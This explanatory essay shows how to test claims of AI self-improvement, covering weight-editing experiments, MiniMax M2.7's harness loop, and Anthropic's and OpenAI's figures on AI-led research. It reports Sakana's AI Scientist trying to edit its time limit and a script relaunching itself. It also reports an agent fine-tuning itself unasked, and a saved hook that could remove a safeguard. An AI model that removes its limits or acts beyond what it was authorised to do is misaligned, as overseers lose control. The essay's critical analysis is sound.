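Suppose a supplier advertises an agent that "rewrites itself to get better every week". The company can check this only after turning it into a longer sentence: this system changed this part of that system, by this person's or program's choice, for this long, with this measured gain, under these limits. The supplier's answers might look like this:

| Question | Supplier's answer |
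|---|---|
| Which system made the change? | The agent, running on a hosted model |
| What did it change? | Its own skill files; it can't reach the harness or the weights |
| By whose choice? | The agent writes each edit, and a program accepts it if a test score rises |
| For how long? | Until the agent edits the same skill again |
| With what gain? | From 58% to 66% on 50 tasks, the same ones the program uses to accept edits |
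| Under what limits? | One edit a week and a fixed test, with no human review |

The advertisement describes real self-modification, but nobody reads the edits. The gain is four tasks out of 50, on a test that was also used to help choose the edits.

It helps to copy the verb and object exactly from the earliest document, because "tried to change" easily becomes "changed" in retelling, and "a model" becomes "itself". Questions that nobody can answer are also worth recording. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Elon Musk as saying that humans are "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as his company xAI improves its Grok models. That may well be true, but it can't be checked because it gives no measure or limit.

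How someone tested a claim matters much more than where it appeared. A blog post that lists every run is better evidence than a journal article that reports only one run.

### Weight editing and the "runaway train"

After the MIT experiments in which GPT-6 Astra edited small models, Hindustan Times reported that some observers foresaw an AI editing its own weights and setting off "a runaway train of recursive self-improvement". Later that month, Fan and colleagues had a model edit a copy of its own weights, which seemed to supply what the MIT experiments lacked. Fan and colleagues call this ability a necessary step toward recursive self-improvement, and write in their abstract that over eight consecutive sessions the model's "accuracy only rises".

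The rising line in the paper can't show whether the model was getting better at editing itself. Every session started from the original weights, and the line shows "the model in use", which means whichever edit the model submitted most recently. Three of the eight sessions submitted one, and the gains over the original were 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order. Three unrelated results will come out in rising order one time in six. If the best session had come first, a worse edit would have replaced it, and the line would have fallen.

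The abstract also gives only the better result from the repair experiment, that the damaged copy regained over 80% of the original accuracy on image tasks. The paper itself also includes the result for held-out maths problems, where the copy regained only 56%. Abstracts usually feature the best numbers, and headline writers pick the best of those, so the five sessions that produced no edit go unmentioned. The Rio Times did better than most by telling its readers that the gains were not stacked.

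A runaway process would require the edited model to do the next round of editing, and to do it better than its predecessor did. Nobody has tested this. The researchers measured the model's accuracy in mathematics and whether it finished its answers, and a model can improve at both without getting better at editing weights.

Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, gave Hindustan Times another reason to doubt the MIT result. He thinks Astra's ability probably emerged only because it had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. If so, Astra may struggle with faults that no one has written about. That reassurance may not last, because later models can train on the November papers too.

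The restated claim is that an open model with 27 billion weights edited a copy of itself when researchers asked it to, using tools they supplied. The best of eight sessions raised accuracy on unseen maths problems by 6.6 points under a fixed token limit, and no session built on another. This supports describing the result as "a step", in the sense that one ingredient now exists, but not as "runaway".

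### MiniMax M2.7 and "its own evolution"

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, calls M2.7 "our first model deeply participating in its own evolution". The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* adds that the model improved its own training process, but DataNorth's *MiniMax releases M2.7* describes the self-evolution loop as part of how the deployed model runs. A customer who read DataNorth's description would expect the rented model to keep improving in use.

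The activities described in MiniMax's announcement all happen during development or testing. An internal version of M2.7 built a harness for the company's researchers. M2.7 now handles 30% to 50% of the reinforcement learning team's workflow, such as reading logs, fixing code and launching experiments, while people make the critical decisions. In this work, the model helps its developers build later models.

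The loop of more than 100 rounds was a separate experiment. M2.7 studied failures, changed harness code, ran tests, and kept or reverted each change, with no person involved. It found better sampling settings, wrote more specific workflow instructions and added a check for repetitive loops. MiniMax lists no changes to any weights. It says M2.7 was optimising "a model's" programming performance, but does not specify whether that model was M2.7.

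The reported gain is 30% on internal tests. From a starting score of 50%, that could mean 65% or 80%, and MiniMax doesn't specify which. The same tests presumably determined which changes were kept, and MiniMax mentions no held-out test, so some of the gain may be luck or overfitting to those tasks. A simple program can also search for good sampling settings, so running one with the same amount of computing would show how much M2.7's judgement added.

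MiniMax reported another experiment more fully. M2.7 entered 22 machine-learning competitions in each of three 24-hour trials, writing notes and criticising its results after each round. The best trial won 15 medals, and the average medal rate across all three was 66.6%, or about 44 medals in 66 attempts. Because MiniMax gave the average as well as the best result, readers can see that the best trial wasn't a fluke. But without a trial that left out the notes, no one can tell how much they improved M2.7's entries.

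The checkable claim is that M2.7 rewrote the harness and settings around a model for over 100 rounds without human involvement, and that the score on internal tests rose by 30%. If that model was M2.7 itself, M2.7 was modifying its own harness during development. The announcement doesn't support DataNorth's account of the deployed model. A customer could put M2.7 in a harness that lets it save notes and skills, but other capable models could also save them in the same harness.

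### The AI Scientist and the time limit

In August 2024, news outlets reported that an AI system had changed its own code to give itself more time. The system, The AI Scientist from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, used language models to generate research ideas, write and run experiments, and draft papers. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), who built it, reported in *The AI Scientist* that when some experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

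"Its own code" here meant the experiment code that the system was supposed to write, not the model's weights or the harness that ran the whole process. In the version that Sakana released, a separate program launches each experiment and stops it after two hours, so a longer limit in the experiment script would not affect that program.

The episode meets two of the three conditions for self-modification, since feedback (the time-out) prompted the edit and no person chose it. It fails the third because the edit applied to only one experiment and did not change the agent for the next. The booking agent's new retry limit, by contrast, was in the harness and affected every later session.

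The reports had a factual basis. The system responded to a restriction by trying to remove it, and Lu and colleagues discussed this as a safety problem. In another run, an experiment script kept relaunching itself until someone intervened. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that the system had little built-in sandboxing, and recommended running it in a container with restricted internet access. A script running with the same permissions as the program that launched it might have been able to edit that program. The episode is therefore fairly good evidence that a limit needs to be stored where the agent can't edit it, though it is only weak evidence about self-modification.

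### Company figures on AI-led research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) kept the quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Other headlines used stronger words, including *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) and *AI is now building AI* (Raj).

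"Leads" is a technical term here for level 4 on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, as Raj explains, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the measured work reached level 5. In ordinary English, whoever leads a project decides what it is for, and people still make that decision at Anthropic.

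Ghaffary also reports that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. That figure covers all work at the "collaborates" level or above, so it already includes the 26%.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic made the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to judge AI-generated work is a risk.

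The size of the jump from under 1% to 26% also depends on where the threshold lies. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them past it at the same time. Working habits would really have changed, but that wouldn't mean Claude had become 26 times as capable. The tasks past the threshold may also account for more or less than a quarter of the progress.

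#### Counting code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Business Standard changed this to an eightfold rise in "output" since 2024 and described the gains as compounding. It also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put the share for September above 90%.

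Code is an input to research, and Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, argues that much more code need not mean proportionally more progress. Suppose a researcher spends half her time on code and half on everything else, and each experiment needs both in fixed amounts. If code took no time, she could run twice as many experiments and would need twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that most of the extra code went to work nobody had thought worth doing before. The fixed amounts are a strong assumption, and Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him. Business Standard cites internal estimates of a fourfold gain in productivity, half the rise in code.

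#### OpenAI's task success rates

OpenAI measures something closer to research. In October, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. The press handled this fairly well. TechRadar put the company's statement that humans remain central in the headline of *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

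OpenAI warned that part of the rise could come from researchers learning what to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If these were the only two kinds of task and monitoring made up a fifth of the total, the overall success rate would be about 36%. If monitoring grew to three-fifths, the rate would rise to about 57% with no change in the agents.

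The September edition, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), adds that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. People also set the research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system.

Infobae reports that the pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. This is a small set of recollections, but it is a better guide to who is directing the research than any count of lines of code.

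#### Which "self" improved

Anthropic writes that AI systems are "increasingly being used to build the next version of themselves". Here too, "themselves" refers to a series of models, each helping staff build a different one. Similarly, The Decoder reports that OpenAI's team was surprised by how much GPT-5.3 Codex had sped up "its own development", meaning that early versions helped the team find training bugs, manage deployment and evaluate tests.

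Companies also define recursive self-improvement differently. OpenAI's November report defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, which is clearly happening. Raj gives Anthropic's meaning as a model building its successor fully autonomously, which isn't. Two companies with identical laboratories could therefore give opposite answers about whether recursive self-improvement is happening, so it helps to record the definition along with the claim.

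Outside checks have begun, but the public can see only part of them. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

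The company figures support the claim that AI now does a large and growing share of the work of building new models, under human direction. They are not evidence that a deployed model changes itself.

### Accounts that claim too little

Somebody who has seen through a few exaggerated headlines may start to dismiss everything. Three common dismissals each contain something true.

**"The weights are frozen, so nothing changes."** Most rented models do have frozen weights, so the provider's tests still describe the model itself. But the customer uses a whole agent, which can change even when the weights don't. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved with its weights frozen, and Shao and colleagues found that an agent with frozen weights refused malware requests far less often once it had saved memories.

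A saved skill or an edited harness file remains after the task ends, unlike a prompt typed into one session. Fan and colleagues overlook this difference when they write in their abstract that improvements from a prompt or harness are gone once the task ends.

**The claim "it is only fine-tuning"** is often fair. According to Business Standard, Microsoft's Frontier Tuning lets models keep learning from an organisation's own workflows after deployment, in separate environments with access controls and evaluations set in advance. The training method is familiar, and people decide what counts as success. But the claim describes only the method. Irregular's agent also used fine-tuning, but nobody had asked it to, and the change affected everything that shared the model. It is more useful to ask who ordered the training and what else uses the same weights than whether the technique is new.

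**"It only writes files."** Most files an agent writes are its work, but its memory, skills, harness code and weights are also files. A file does nothing until a program loads it, so its effect depends on which program reads it, when, and with what permissions. The booking agent doesn't change itself by saving a report in a folder that nobody opens, but it may remove a safeguard by saving ten lines in the folder from which the harness loads its hooks.

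A more sophisticated dismissal applies to AI research as a whole. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the next. He added that attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems had brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. He is right about the history, and it's a useful reminder that the process didn't begin this autumn. But a definition that covers both occasional code suggestions and an agent that runs experiments for days obscures how much has changed between them. The contribution to ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, reported two months later, also suggests that his judgement about creativity may not last.

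In the same report, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, pointed to Anthropic's charts as a sign that research is getting closer to full autonomy. The trend supports that claim, but it is much weaker evidence of how far research still has to go, because the index had recorded no fully autonomous work and the last part of a task may be the hardest to hand over.

Dismissals often begin as accurate descriptions of an older system. "A language model can't improve its own weights by editing them directly" would have seemed safe to say in October 2026, but Fan and colleagues published a counterexample in November.

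Such statements are safer with a date and a condition. "As of December 2026, the booking agent can't change its model, because the provider holds the weights" is accurate, and readers can see from it when to check again. If the shipping company switches to a self-hosted model, the statement may become false that day, even though nobody has edited the agent itself.
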